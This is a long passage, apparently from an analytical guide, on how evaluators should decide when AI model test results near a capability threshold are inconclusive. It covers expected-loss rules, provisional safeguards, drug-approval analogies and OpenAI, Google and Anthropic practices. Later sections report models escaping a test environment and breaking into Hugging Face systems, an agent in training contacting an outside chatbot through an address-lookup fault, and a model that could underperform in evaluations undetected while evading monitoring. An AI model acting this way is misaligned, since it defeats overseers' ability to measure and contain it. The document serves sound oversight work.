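The expected-loss rule would probably have given a definite verdict. With a flat prior, there is only about a 9% chance that the model's true accuracy is 95% or more. Failing the model would therefore be the best choice unless the loss from deferring were less than about a tenth of the loss from wrongly failing a good model.

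Epstein also reports weaknesses in how the rule worked. Epstein raised the threshold from 90% after seeing the results, although the interval contains both the old and new values. The rule set no maximum number of questions, so checking the results repeatedly would inflate the error rate. The verdict would also change to a fail if the answer key were wrong on two of the questions marked correct for the leader, and Epstein had already corrected one error in the key.

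İşcan (2026), in *Requirement-Bound Verified Commissioning*, fixed a rule before anyone wrote the test tasks. A small language model reads an engineer's description of a machine and proposes what a sensor measures and which direction counts as positive. A separate program releases only the proposals it can derive from the text and, where necessary, one answer from the user. The claim to test was that at most 5% of released proposals are wrong.

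| Verdict | Condition, using one-sided 95% limits |
|---|---|
| Supported | The upper limit on the error rate is 5% or less |
| Refuted | The lower limit is above 5% |
| Inconclusive | Anything else |

Under this rule, a short run of successes is not enough for a favourable verdict. Even with no errors, it takes at least 59 releases to support a claim that the error rate is below 5%, because a system with a 5% error rate would get through 58 without an error slightly more than 5% of the time. A claim that the rate is below 10% takes at least 29. Because tasks may resemble one another, İşcan also treats an error-free result as inconclusive if it covers fewer than two thirds of the 24 machines or if one machine supplies more than 20% of the releases.

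The program released 83 proposals with no errors. The upper bound on its error rate was therefore 3.54%, which is below the 5% limit, so the verdict was "supported". In later work outside the benchmark, one of the 146 proposals it released was wrong. That is compatible with the 5% limit, but it shows why an error-free test should not be reported as an error rate of zero.

*SFGA* (Tian, Ding and colleagues, 2026) describes a gate for deciding whether to buy training data, which adds a band of fixed width around the threshold. The gate scores a dataset for diversity, usefulness and repetition. A score is borderline if its interval contains the threshold or if the score is within 0.05 of it. The gate also requires at least 20 observations and an interval no wider than 0.25. If any score is borderline or too imprecise, or if the scores disagree, the case goes to a debate in which one AI model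 argues for buying, another argues against, and a third decides.

On 60 artificial cases, the gate reached the right decision 90% of the time, compared with 75% for statistics alone and 83% for sending everything to debate. But the usefulness of an inconclusive verdict depends on how reliable the next procedure is. The gate sent 50 of the 60 cases to debate, where swapping the order of the two advocates changed the decision 52% of the time.

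The fixed band is the other feature to copy with care, because it doesn't shrink as evidence accumulates, unlike a band based on the standard error. In the running example, a five-point band would leave the verdict inconclusive for every model that scored between 45% and 55%, however many tasks it attempted. A fixed band makes sense only as a rough allowance for shared error.

Zhao, Yin and colleagues at Meta (2026), in *Beyond Update Counts*, distinguish inconclusive results from undefined ones. They tested methods for editing facts stored in a language model and allowed at most 5 points of damage to unrelated answers. One method did an estimated 4.64 points of damage, with a range of 3.08 to 6.42. The estimate was within the limit, but the range extended above it, so the verdict was inconclusive. A result is undefined if a measurement is missing or invalid, and a method passes overall only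 if it passes every required check. The distinction is useful because more data can settle an inconclusive result, while an undefined one requires someone to repair the test.

*Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (Lonkar, November 2026) describes a framework for AI agents that propose changes to their own prompts, memory or tools. The agent keeps its existing version after either a rejection or an inconclusive result, but the framework logs the two separately. Developers can then drop a change that made the agent worse and consider a larger test for one that remains uncertain. In simulations with 5,000 samples for each measurement, the framework accepted only 53–76% of the beneficial changes, depending on how biased the scoring was. With 20,000 samples it accepted all of them, so the smaller tests had missed the rest for lack of data. Lonkar has not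 yet tried the framework on a real agent.

### What to settle before the test

Before the first run, the evaluators should write down what will happen if the verdict is inconclusive. The table gives a possible plan for the running example.

| Item | Plan |
|---|---|
| Scores that trigger it | 41 to 48 successes in the first 100 tasks |
| Next test | 100 new tasks of the same kind |
| Budget | $10 million, nearly all of it the cost of delay |
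| Deadline | Two days after the first score |
| Default if the test is unfinished | Treat the model as crossed |
| Who decides | A named person who does not answer to the product team |

The plan allows only two verdicts after the second test. The evaluators return to the ordinary guard band and clear the model if it has solved 90 or fewer of the 200 tasks. A model exactly at the threshold would have roughly a 10% chance of being cleared over both stages, about the same as with a single test. The second test doesn't raise the error rate here because the first stage is stricter about clearing models than the ordinary band, and it classifies models with 49 or more successes as having crossed the threshold without testing them again.

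New tasks don't reduce shared error, so evaluators who suspect a lot of it should plan a different kind of test, with a longer deadline and a larger budget. In *Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery*, Ning, Zhong and colleagues (2026) audit claims that AI agents have made discoveries. They require a reason for every inconclusive verdict, either an incomplete audit or statistical uncertainty, which helps evaluators decide what kind of test to run next. They left two claims open, one for each reason.

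The budget and deadline also need to be firm. Lonkar permits extra samples only if the evaluators planned them or use a statistical method that remains valid when they check the results repeatedly. The framework requires each mandatory check to have an owner and a stated action if it fails. A limited trial of a new version must have a stopping condition and a person with the authority to stop it.

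If an unfinished test meant release without safeguards, the developer would gain by letting the deadline pass. Requiring safeguards by default gives the developer a reason to finish the test on time.

### When the question never closes

For some models, the verdict will stay inconclusive however long the evaluators test them. Under the interval method, a model exactly at the threshold has a 95% chance of an inconclusive verdict at any planned sample size. Models slightly off the threshold can take thousands of tasks to resolve. At a steady score of 44%, the interval excludes the threshold after about 260 tasks, but this takes about 2,400 tasks at 48% and about 9,600 at 49%. With a shared error of 5 points, no number of tasks would be enough at any of these scores.

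The remedy is to make the last planned test end in a verdict to treat the model either as having crossed the threshold or as not having crossed it. Evaluators don't have to claim knowledge they lack, because the verdict is a decision about safeguards. They can treat the model as having crossed and still report that the probability of a crossing is only 15%. Leaving the question open is also a decision about safeguards, usually one that nobody has weighed.

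Evaluators can also overuse the inconclusive verdict because it spares them a hard decision. *CoworkerBench* (2026), a test of AI agents in a simulated company, discourages this by instructing graders to decide whenever the evidence allows. A grader who marks a claim "undecidable" must give a reason, and the whole run then has no score until someone rewrites the claim or grades it again. Publishing how often evaluators give this verdict would also help, because readers could see if an evaluator rarely reaches a decision. *Ontology-Based Contextual AI Evaluations (OB-CAIE) Methodology* (2026) reports a "cannot be determined" rate beside the pass and fail rates.

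### Tests that are weak on purpose

A developer who expects an unfavourable verdict could run a test too small to reach one. Suppose a model's true success rate is 55%, the evaluators use the interval method, and an inconclusive verdict has no consequences. The chance that the model avoids safeguards then depends on the size of the test.

| Tasks | Chance of avoiding safeguards |
|---|---|
| 25 | 93% |
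| 100 | 83% |
| 400 | 48% |
| 1,600 | 2% |

Treating the model as having crossed the threshold when the verdict is inconclusive removes most of the incentive to run weak tests, since a weak test would then lead to safeguards. Missing results need the same treatment, or a developer could leave out the inconvenient ones. *StructureClaw* (2026), which tests AI agents on structural engineering, counts a whole scenario as unsuccessful if a required result is unavailable.

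The default doesn't stop a developer from running many small tests and submitting the one that came out well. Ning and colleagues designed their audits assuming that the party making a claim may act strategically. They fix the number of runs in advance, and every audit that starts uses up part of a total allowance for error, even if nobody finishes it. They also require control tasks, which show that the test procedure works, before they count a lack of findings as evidence. In their main audits, all 96 fresh attempts to reproduce each result failed, which put the upper limit on the chance of reproducing it at 4.68%, just under the 5% they had set. For a capability test, the equivalent requirements would be a minimum number of tasks and, as with red-teaming, a trial of the setup on a model known to have the capability.

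### Mistaking "inconclusive" for "safe"

Under a flat prior, half of the models that get an inconclusive verdict from the interval method have crossed the threshold. With the cost method, a deferral cost of 0.4 units and R = 9, the share is 27%. Both shares are far above 10%, the point below which clearing is the better of the two verdicts, so a busy reader may be wrongly reassured by the phrase "no conclusive evidence of a crossing".

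Favourable results make it more tempting to pass a check that lacks required evidence. *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026) describes a safety-critical engineering study in which the calculated stresses looked good, with ratios of at most 0.526. But the study had also required evidence that the calculations had converged, meaning that finer ones would give nearly the same answer, and this evidence was missing. The affected checks went to adjudication instead of passing, and no one changed a threshold or criterion to make them pass.

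Evaluators can make the misreading harder by publishing the probability and the action along with the verdict. For the model that solved 44 tasks, the notice could read: "The verdict is inconclusive, and we have not cleared this model. The probability that it has crossed the threshold is about 12%. A second test is due to end on Thursday. If it is unfinished by then, we will treat the model as having crossed the threshold."

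## Provisional safeguards while testing continues

In the calculations so far, the developer keeps the model out of use until the second test's verdict, at a cost of $5 million a day. The developer could instead release the model immediately under *provisional safeguards*, protections that apply during testing and that the developer removes or strengthens after the verdict. For a hacking model, the developer might sell only to vetted customers and have staff watch for signs of an attack.

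### A third action

Suppose provisional safeguards cost $30 million over the six months in the worked estimate, compared with $100 million for full safeguards. If the model is over the threshold, the provisional safeguards prevent $780 million of the $1 billion in harm.

If the model is below the threshold, the loss is the $30 million, or 0.3 units. If the model has crossed, $220 million of harm gets through, but the safeguards cost $70 million less than full ones. The loss compared with the right verdict is therefore $150 million, or 1.5 units. The expected losses of the three actions are

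clear: 9 × p

provisional safeguards: 0.3 × (1 − p) + 1.5 × p = 0.3 + 1.2 × p

full safeguards: 1 − p.

Provisional safeguards have the smallest expected loss when p is between 0.3/7.8, or about 3.8%, and 0.7/2.2, or about 32%. Clearing is best below that range, and full safeguards are best above it. With a standard error of 5 points, the range corresponds to scores between about 41% and 48%.

| Successes in 100 tasks | Probability of crossing | Clear | Provisional safeguards | Full safeguards |
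|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 2.3% | **0.20** | 0.33 | 0.98 |
| 42 | 5.5% | 0.49 | **0.37** | 0.95 |
| 44 | 11.5% | 1.04 | **0.44** | 0.88 |
| 46 | 21% | 1.91 | **0.55** | 0.79 |
| 48 | 34% | 3.10 | 0.71 | **0.66** |
| 50 | 50% | 4.50 | 0.90 | **0.50** |

For the model that solved 44 tasks, provisional safeguards halve the expected loss. Under the deferral rule, the loss from waiting was fixed at 0.4 units, but here people use the model during testing, so the loss depends on whether it has crossed the threshold.

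The middle range exists only if the share of harm that provisional safeguards prevent is larger than their cost as a share of the cost of full safeguards. These cost 30% as much as full safeguards and prevent 78% of the harm. If they prevented only 30%, the loss from a model over the threshold would be 6.3 units, and at every score one of the two ordinary verdicts would be at least as good as provisional safeguards. A low-cost measure that a determined attacker can easily bypass may not meet this condition.

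Who gains from provisional safeguards also depends on the score. At 44%, they save the developer $70 million compared with full safeguards but add $25 million to the public's expected harm. With one success fewer, the evaluators would otherwise have cleared the model, so provisional safeguards cost the developer $30 million and cut the public's expected harm from about $81 million to $18 million.

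### Less to gain from testing, and less hurry

At 44%, the expected loss before further testing is now 0.44 units instead of 0.88. Learning the true capability would still reduce that loss to zero, so the EVPI also falls to 0.44. Further runs lose value for the same reason.

| New tasks | EVSI with two verdicts | EVSI with provisional safeguards available |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.37 | 0.08 |
| 100 | 0.48 | 0.14 |
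| 400 | 0.68 | 0.28 |
| Unlimited | 0.88 | 0.44 |

These figures again assume no shared error. Small batches lose the most value because they often leave provisional safeguards as the best action, with a 42% chance of this after 100 new tasks and 19% after 400.

The cost of waiting falls even further. If the losses build up evenly over six months, a day under provisional safeguards has an expected loss of about $240,000, compared with $5 million for a day with the model out of use. The two-day test of 100 tasks is still worth running, though its net value drops from $38 million to about $14 million. An eight-day test of 400 tasks is now better, with a net value of about $26 million.

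But nobody has to run the 400-task test on any particular day. Postponing it by one day forgoes about $150,000, which is easy to justify if the team is busy with another release, but doing so every day for six months forgoes the whole $28 million. Repeated postponements like these make provisional measures permanent without anyone deciding that they should be.

The developer may also prefer not to settle whether the model has crossed the threshold. Suppose it pays for the safeguards and bears none of the harm. Provisional safeguards cost it $30 million, while a conclusive test would cost it $100 million if the model has crossed and nothing otherwise. It therefore wants a conclusive test only while the probability of a crossing is below 30%. A developer that expects the model to be cleared will hurry to finish testing, but a disappointing first batch of results gives it a reason to stall.

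Sometimes keeping the provisional safeguards is the right decision. With a shared error of 5 points, the model that scored 44% has a 20% chance of having crossed the threshold, and provisional safeguards are still the best option. Even after unlimited runs of the same test, there would be a 48% chance that they were still the best option. If no different kind of test is available, the developer should adopt the safeguards as a standing policy, with a permanent budget and staff, and stop describing them as provisional.

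### When a release cannot be undone

The three-action calculation assumes that the developer can change the safeguards later. A company that hosts a model on its own servers can change them, sometimes abruptly. *The Government Just Told OpenAI to Slow GPT-5.6 Down*, a blog post, describes how a government directive took Anthropic's Fable 5 offline while customers were using it in their work. Narrowing access can harm people who have come to rely on the model.

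Nobody can recall copies of a model's weights once they are published, so *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes tiers of release, with a risk assessment determining the degree of openness. Thinking Machines, an AI developer, describes a similar plan in *A Safe Path to Open Weights*. It intends to move in stages towards "the most open option the evidence supports".

Economists worked out the value of keeping such a choice open by studying decisions about wild land. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) showed that uncertainty about environmental costs can reduce the net benefit of an activity, so an efficient policy will generally restrict that activity. This holds even if the decision-maker is not averse to risk and compares only average outcomes, provided that they can learn something by waiting.

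### A two-period example

Suppose the developer is deciding whether to publish the weights of the model that scored 44%. The decision covers two six-month periods, and the developer will learn at the end of the first whether the model has crossed the threshold. Compared with safely hosted access, publication gives users an extra 1.5 units of benefit per period. If the model has crossed the threshold, publication also causes 10 units of harm per period, equal to the $1 billion in the worked estimate.

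With an 11.5% chance of a crossing, the expected harm is 1.15 units per period. Publication therefore has an expected net benefit of 0.35 units per period, and an analyst who looked only at averages would recommend it.

| Plan | First period | Second period | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish now | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.70 |
| Host now, publish later whatever happens | 0 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Host now, publish later only if the model is below the threshold | 0 | 1.33 | 1.33 |

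Under the last plan, the developer publishes in the second period with 88.5% probability and never publishes a model that has crossed the threshold, so the plan's expected value is 0.885 × 1.5 = 1.33 units. Waiting is worth nearly twice as much as publishing now, even though publishing now looks worthwhile on its own.

Fisher and Hanemann (1989), in *Option Value*, define the value of the option as the gain from being able to learn, given that the decision-maker has not yet committed:

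option value = average of the best later choice − best later choice on average.

Here it is 1.33 − 0.35 = 0.98 units. The developer should publish now only if the first period's net benefit exceeds that amount, but the net benefit is 0.35. The gross benefit to users would have to be about 2.1 units per period, instead of 1.15, to justify publishing now.

Hosting first is the better choice only because the developer can't recall published weights and would learn something by waiting. If it could recall the weights, it should publish now and withdraw them if the model turned out to have crossed the threshold, for a total of 0.35 + 1.33 = 1.68 units. If waiting taught it nothing, it should also publish now, because hosting first would only give up 0.35 units. Even imperfect knowledge can justify waiting. If the developer learned only the results of 100 more tasks, waiting would still be worth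 0.84 units, compared with 0.70 for publishing now.

This option value is related to the EVPI but differs from it. The best plan without learning is to publish now, so perfect information adds 1.33 − 0.70 = 0.63 units to the best total, which is less than the option value of 0.98. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, argued that the environmental option value equals the value of being able to postpone an investment, as financial economists define it. Traeger (2014), in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, distinguishes the two. The environmental measure is the value of what the decision-maker learns after holding back (0.98 in the example), and the financial measure is the net gain from holding back (0.63).

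Fisher and Hanemann use the example of a wild relative of corn that grows in a remote part of Mexico and might help breeders develop a perennial crop. In their partly hypothetical figures, developing the land has expected future benefits of $3.11 billion, compared with $0.76 billion for preserving it. The option value is $0.33 billion. Development should go ahead only if its immediate benefits exceed those of preservation by more than $0.33 billion, so the option value makes development harder to justify without ruling it out.

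They assume that developing the land does not affect what people learn about its value, which needs checking for AI. Publishing a model produces information because outside researchers can study it and criminals can try to use it. The case for waiting would be weaker if publication were the only way to get that information, but the developer can run more tasks and watch for misuse among customers using a hosted version without publishing the model.

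Irreversibility can also count against waiting. OECD's *Quasi-option value* gives the example of climate policy, where money spent on controls is hard to recover, but warming during a delay is also hard to reverse. The calculation for an AI model should likewise include the losses from delaying release. The developer may permanently lose customers, and defenders may go without a tool while attackers use a competitor's. *Quasi-option value* also cites a study of forests in Costa Rica in which option value mattered much less than ordinary valuation questions, such as what the forests were worth to the rest of the world. Similarly, a poor estimate of the harm from a model near a threshold could distort the decision more than ignoring option value would.

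### Medicines approved before the evidence is complete

For decades, medical regulators have sometimes approved drugs on early evidence and required manufacturers to complete further studies. Releasing an AI model under provisional safeguards is similar because people get access before the evidence is complete.

The European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EC) No 507/2006* (2006) set four conditions for such an approval:

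- the drug's benefits outweigh its risks on the evidence so far;
- the manufacturer is likely to be able to supply the missing data;
- the drug meets a need that existing treatments do not;
- the benefit of immediate access outweighs the risk of acting before the data are complete.

The regulation as adopted makes the approval valid for one year at a time. The manufacturer must apply for renewal six months before the approval expires and report on the progress of its studies. The regulator publishes the required studies and their deadlines, and the package leaflet tells patients that the approval is conditional.

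American law has no such expiry date. *Expedited approval of drugs for serious or life-threatening diseases or conditions*, a section of the U.S. Code, allows the government to approve a drug based on its effect on an early sign, such as tumour shrinkage, that is "reasonably likely to predict clinical benefit". The government must set the conditions for any required follow-up study by the date of approval, and may require the study to have begun by then. It may withdraw the approval if the manufacturer doesn't pursue the study diligently or if the study fails to confirm the benefit. *Expedited Program for Serious Conditions* (2024), a draft guide from the US Food and Drug Administration, advises against this kind of approval if a confirmatory trial isn't feasible.

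That advice applies to provisional safeguards, which make sense only if some feasible test could settle whether the model has crossed the threshold. In British work on health spending, Claxton (2012) argues that even a treatment that looks cost-effective may be better restricted to research if general approval would make the research impossible. Significant unrecoverable costs are another reason to delay general approval.

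### What happened to the promised studies

Ronnebaum, in *Trends and Postmarketing Outcomes of Accelerated Approvals*, reviewed these American approvals from 1992 to 2025. Regulators had confirmed the benefit for 60%, studies were continuing for 26%, and 14% had ended in withdrawal. The average time to full approval fell from 57 months for the period up to 2014 to 38 months afterwards. Some of that drop may be illusory, because the average doesn't yet include the slowest recent studies, which are still running.

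Europe has been slower to resolve conditional approvals for cancer drugs, even though each approval expires after a year unless renewed. Urroz-Elizalde, Moraga-Alapont and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional approval of oncology medicines in Europe (2017–2022)*, followed 26 drugs until March 2025. Ten had gained standard approval, two had left the market, and 14 were still conditional. The median time to an outcome was about four and a half years, long enough for four renewals of a one-year approval. Only four of the 14 had passed the last deadline set for their studies, and regulators had planned the long wait for the other ten from the start.

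Missed deadlines are common in the United States. Dardouri and DiStefano, in *The Scale of Prolonged Uncertainty*, counted 24 overdue study requirements in January 2026. The median delay was under five months, but seven were more than a year late, one of them by almost five years. *Comparison of the conditional approvals for anticancer drugs supported by single-arm trials* found that 18 of 67 American cancer approvals awaiting confirmation had passed their deadline, compared with 4 of 78 in China. Drugs whose approvals the United States withdrew had stayed in use for an average of five years. Hilzenrath's 2026 investigation, *The Drugs and Devices Have Been on the Market for Years*, found similar delays in studies that the FDA ordered for other drugs and for medical devices.

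Disappointing results tend to come later than good ones. According to *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines*, trials that showed a high benefit finished after a median of 2.3 years, compared with 3.9 years for the rest. Manufacturers may hurry when they expect good news, but the difference could also be innocent, because large effects take less time to detect.

Early access still helped many patients. Naci, Shahzad and colleagues (2025) estimated in *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs* that about 179,000 people on Medicare, the American insurance programme for older people, received cancer drugs under this kind of approval and gained some 76,000 years of life, at an extra cost to Medicare of about $263,000 per year gained. But three approvals accounted for 68% of the gain, and 17% of the patients received drugs for uses that regulators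 or manufacturers later withdrew. A programme can therefore be worthwhile on average even if later evidence would reverse many of its individual decisions, which is a reason to finish the studies.

### Expiry dates and removal conditions

The European record suggests that an expiry date has little effect if renewal is routine. The regulation keeps an approval valid while a renewal application is pending, so that patients don't lose a drug because of paperwork. A similar clause for AI models would let a developer postpone full safeguards by applying for renewal. If testing is unfinished on the expiry date, full safeguards should replace the provisional ones by default.

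A strict expiry date has a price. If the model's probability of having crossed is still 11.5% on that date, full safeguards have an expected loss of 0.88 units instead of 0.44. But a late result is itself evidence. Suppose a test that is going to clear the model finishes on time 90% of the time, and one with bad news for the developer finishes on time only half the time. If models below the threshold always produce the first kind of test and models over it the second, a missed deadline raises the probability of a crossing from 11.5% to

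(0.115 × 0.5)/(0.115 × 0.5 + 0.885 × 0.1) ≈ 39%.

This is above the 32% cutoff, so full safeguards would now be the best action. The two completion rates are invented. A broken server would justify a short extension, but the evaluators should ask why the result is late before agreeing to one.

Developers should also have the test ready before the provisional release begins. Citeline's *Accelerated Approvals Convert Much Faster If Confirmatory Trial Already Underway* reports FDA data in which cancer drugs took an average of three years to gain full approval if the confirmatory trial was already running at first approval, and 4.9 years if it started later. Part of the difference is the head start itself, and manufacturers that begin early may also be better organised or more confident in their drug. A developer still needs that head start to get an answer before the safeguards expire.

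The conditions for removing the safeguards should be scores, fixed in advance. With the losses in the running example, they would be as follows.

| Total tasks | Remove the safeguards at or below | Move to full safeguards at or above |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 41.2% | 47.6% |
| 200 | 43.7% | 48.3% |
| 500 | 46.0% | 48.9% |

The cutoffs apply only to planned looks at the data. If the final score still lies between the cutoffs, the developer can keep the safeguards as a standing policy only after someone outside the product team agrees that no available test is worth running.

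Strengthening the safeguards should not depend on the developer's consent. Before American regulators can withdraw an approval, they must notify the manufacturer, explain their reasons, offer a meeting and an appeal, and invite public comments. Ronnebaum found that manufacturers themselves requested 92% of withdrawals. An AI developer can agree before release that a score above the upper cutoff will trigger full safeguards within a stated number of days, and that those safeguards will stay in force during any appeal.

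The change can still be narrow. *FDA Withdraws Zepzelca Approval for Previously Treated Small Cell Lung Cancer* (Attobrah, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the FDA withdrew its approval for one use of a lung cancer drug after the confirmatory trial failed to show longer survival. The FDA left in place a separate approval for using the drug in combination with another. Similarly, a developer that hosts its model can restrict hacking tasks without changing the rest of the service, if it can reliably distinguish those tasks from others.

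## What AI developers do near a capability threshold

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have all had to make decisions about models near a capability threshold, and they rely mainly on expert judgement. Their procedures include several parts of an expected-loss rule, such as follow-up tests and early safeguards, but not the numbers that would determine when to use each part.

### OpenAI's quick tests and deep dives

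The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels of testing. Every model it covers goes through *scalable evaluations*, automated tests meant to keep pace with frequent releases. Each test has an *indicative threshold*, a score chosen beforehand as a sign that the model may have reached High or Critical capability. The second level, *deep dives*, is slower and includes expert red-teaming, laboratory studies and assessments by outside organisations.

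The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company leaders. The group can determine whether the model has crossed the threshold or ask for a deep dive. Senior management can accept or reject the group's recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees those decisions.

A request for a deep dive is much like an inconclusive verdict, but OpenAI sets no range of scores, budget or deadline for it, and no default verdict if the work is unfinished. The framework does have one cautious asymmetry, in that it describes clearing a model only when the scores stay below the indicative thresholds, and even then the group "may" clear it but doesn't have to.

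The protection this gives depends on where OpenAI sets the indicative threshold. In the running example, an indicative threshold of 50% would amount to direct comparison and would flag a model exactly at the capability threshold about half the time. An indicative threshold of 41% would flag such a model 96% of the time.

OpenAI wants its tests to have high precision and high recall. *Recall* is the share of real crossings that a test detects, and *precision* is the share of its alarms that are correct. Near a threshold, the two goals conflict. Suppose evaluators give the 100-task test to 100 models with a true success rate of 52% and another 100 with a true success rate of 45%.

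| Rule | Crossings caught | False alarms | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct comparison | 66 | 16 | 66% | 80% |
| Guard band of 6.4 points | 95 | 61 | 95% | 61% |

Someone has to decide how much precision to give up for recall, and that requires a loss ratio.

OpenAI's framework handles shared error more explicitly. OpenAI tests versions of its models that rarely refuse, using the best available tools, and still treats the result of any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what the model can do. If a model deliberately underperforms, OpenAI suggests overcoming the underperformance or using a conservative upper bound on the model's ability. These measures move the estimate in the right direction, but OpenAI doesn't specify how far to move it.

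The size of that correction now matters more. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with the model GPT-6 Astra, reports that when testers pushed Astra to evade monitoring, it could underperform in evaluations without being detected. This finding would weaken a verdict that a similar model was below some other threshold, though it doesn't weaken the Critical rating OpenAI had already given Astra in cybersecurity.

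### Precaution without proof in biology

In July 2025, OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, a system that can browse the web and operate software, as High capability in biology and chemistry, although it had no definitive evidence that the system had crossed that threshold. It made the same decision for GPT-5 in August.

An expected-loss rule can justify both decisions. With a 10% cutoff, the developer should add safeguards long before it has definitive evidence. The case for adding them also gets stronger with each release, because OpenAI expects to reuse most safeguards from one model to the next. In the worked estimate, cutting their cost from $100 million to $30 million lowers the cutoff from 10% to 3%.

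Cheaper safeguards also make perfect information less valuable. For the model that scored 44%, it was worth $88 million when safeguards cost $100 million. If safeguards cost $30 million, it is worth only about $27 million, because less money is wasted when the model turns out not to need them. A developer that has already built safeguards may therefore be right to apply them and skip an expensive laboratory study. It still has to test for the next threshold, where the existing safeguards may be too weak.

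OpenAI later took a similar approach in cybersecurity. Coulton (*OpenAI*, December 2025) reported that the company was planning as though new models could pose a High risk. In February 2026, OpenAI released the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity.

### How OpenAI reached a verdict on Astra

The decision on Astra was harder because no earlier model had reached Critical. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company based its "cannot rule out" statement of 7 August on a few days of internal tests and expert assessments. It tightened its security controls and paused only the work on Astra that didn't yet meet them. It also began monitoring Astra in all uses that let it take actions.

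These controls were in effect provisional safeguards. Under the framework, OpenAI must halt development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI instead allowed work to continue where the new controls were in place. Whether this was the best of the three actions depends on how much harm the controls prevented and how much of a burden they imposed. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives part of that burden, estimating that monitoring adds about 20% to the computation it monitors. OpenAI gave no estimate of the harm prevented.

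OpenAI also paused some training for two weeks, but the possible threshold crossing was only one reason. Another was that in July, during an internal cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI models had escaped their test environment and broken into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra wasn't involved in that incident. The pause is therefore weak evidence of how OpenAI responds when an uncertain threshold verdict is the only reason to act.

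OpenAI then needed better evidence. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of writing attacks for known software flaws, but it might have seen some of the solutions during training, and repeating the test would not have corrected for that. OpenAI instead built a new test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, a widely used JavaScript engine. Astra did far better on it than OpenAI's previous model and also used two previously unknown flaws.

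With 20 tasks, the standard error of a success rate near one half is about 11 percentage points, so this test alone could not have settled a close case. Experts also tested Astra on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, and it found new flaws in both and combined them into working attacks. OpenAI based its 1 September verdict on this evidence and released the model two days later.

A working attack in such a demonstration proves that the model can produce one, whereas a failed attempt may only mean that the testers didn't try the right approach. Strong demonstrations can therefore confirm in under four weeks that a model has crossed a threshold, while ruling this out might take much longer. Confirmation still involves some judgement. One form of the Critical threshold requires attacks on "many" hardened systems, and OpenAI described attacks on a browser, an operating system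 and a JavaScript engine. It is plausible to infer from these few systems that the model could attack many, but the uncertainty in that inference can't be measured with a standard error.

OpenAI planned to give a small group of testers access to Astra's advanced cyber abilities first, and then to extend access to more defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. It warned that the safeguards would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, at first more often than it intended in the long run. It promised to adjust them but did not publish conditions for loosening them.

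The Hugging Face incident also exposes a gap in the usual calculation of what a test is worth. The net value of testing should be

EVSI − cost of the runs − cost of the delay − expected harm from the test itself.

In the running example, suppose each day of testing carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of an escape that does $1 billion of damage. That adds $1 million of expected damage to the $5 million daily cost of delay. If the chance were 1 in 100, the expected damage would be $10 million a day, twice the cost of delay, and evaluators should spend money on containment before they buy more runs.

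### What the November 2026 changes replaced

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, divides the company's handling of a model into research, internal use and external release. A safety review now has to assess both the model and its safeguards before the model moves to the next stage (日本時事新聞, *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内*, 2026).

| Practice | Earlier arrangement | Arrangement by November 2026 |
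|---|---|---|
| Internet access in research | An internal software service gave escaped models a route out | Three layers of isolation cut training off from the internet |
| Monitoring | Only the uses judged most risky | All research and internal use of the most advanced models |
| Stopping a job | Staff pause it if they can't dismiss a serious alert within 30 minutes | An automatic stop if a model reaches the internet, and a central system that halts output within 35 seconds of an order |
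| Review | Mainly before external release, earlier for Critical models | Before each move to a new stage |

OpenAI's 30-minute rule, described in August, required staff to stop unless they could show that the alert was false, which made it a good example of a default for an unsettled question. An incident on 20 September suggests that the rule didn't work well. An agent in training sent questions to an outside chatbot by using a fault in the system that looks up internet addresses. According to 日本時事新聞, the monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but staff took two and a half hours to stop the job. If the August rule applied to this alert, they missed the limit by about two hours, a delay that an automatic stop would remove.

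These changes replaced the controls around a model under development, but not the use of High and Critical to reach verdicts. In May, when OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework, it had called the Preparedness Framework "the foundation" of its approach (OpenAI, 2026). In August it promised to revise the Preparedness Framework. By late September, according to OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, it was also working on rules for *safety cases*, structured arguments from evidence that a training run is acceptably safe.

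Whether a model is judged to have crossed the threshold now matters less, though. If every advanced model already has isolation and monitoring, a model that crosses undetected still has those protections. In the worked estimate, if routine controls prevented half of the $1 billion in harm, the stronger safeguards would prevent only the other $500 million. The loss ratio would fall from 9 to 4, and the guard band would shrink from 6.4 points to 4.2.

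### Buffers for progress between tests

Google calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) adds *alert thresholds*, meant to warn that a model may reach a critical level before the next full assessment. When a model reaches an alert threshold, Google assesses how close the model is to the critical level, consults experts as needed and decides on a response.

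The gap between the two thresholds is Google's safety buffer, which allows for progress after a test. A guard band is similar but allows for error in the test score itself, so a developer that tests only occasionally needs both.

Suppose that in the running example successive versions of the model gain about 2 points a month, give or take 1, and the next assessment is three months away. The evaluators should expect a gain of 6 points, with an uncertainty of 3. Combining this with the standard error of 5 points gives

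√(5² + 3²) ≈ 5.8 points.

To keep the probability of a crossing before the next assessment at or below 10%, developers need a margin of 6 + 1.28 × 5.8, or about 13.5 points. The highest score that leaves this margin is 36.5%. If the next assessment were six months away, that maximum would be 28%.

Anthropic tried to set a buffer of this kind in its first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, but measured it as a sixfold increase in scale instead of in months. In an October 2024 review of the policy's first year, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that its tests in one domain had not been designed to establish the buffer and that it could not predict the buffer confidently with its methods. It had relied on rough predictions and past observations.

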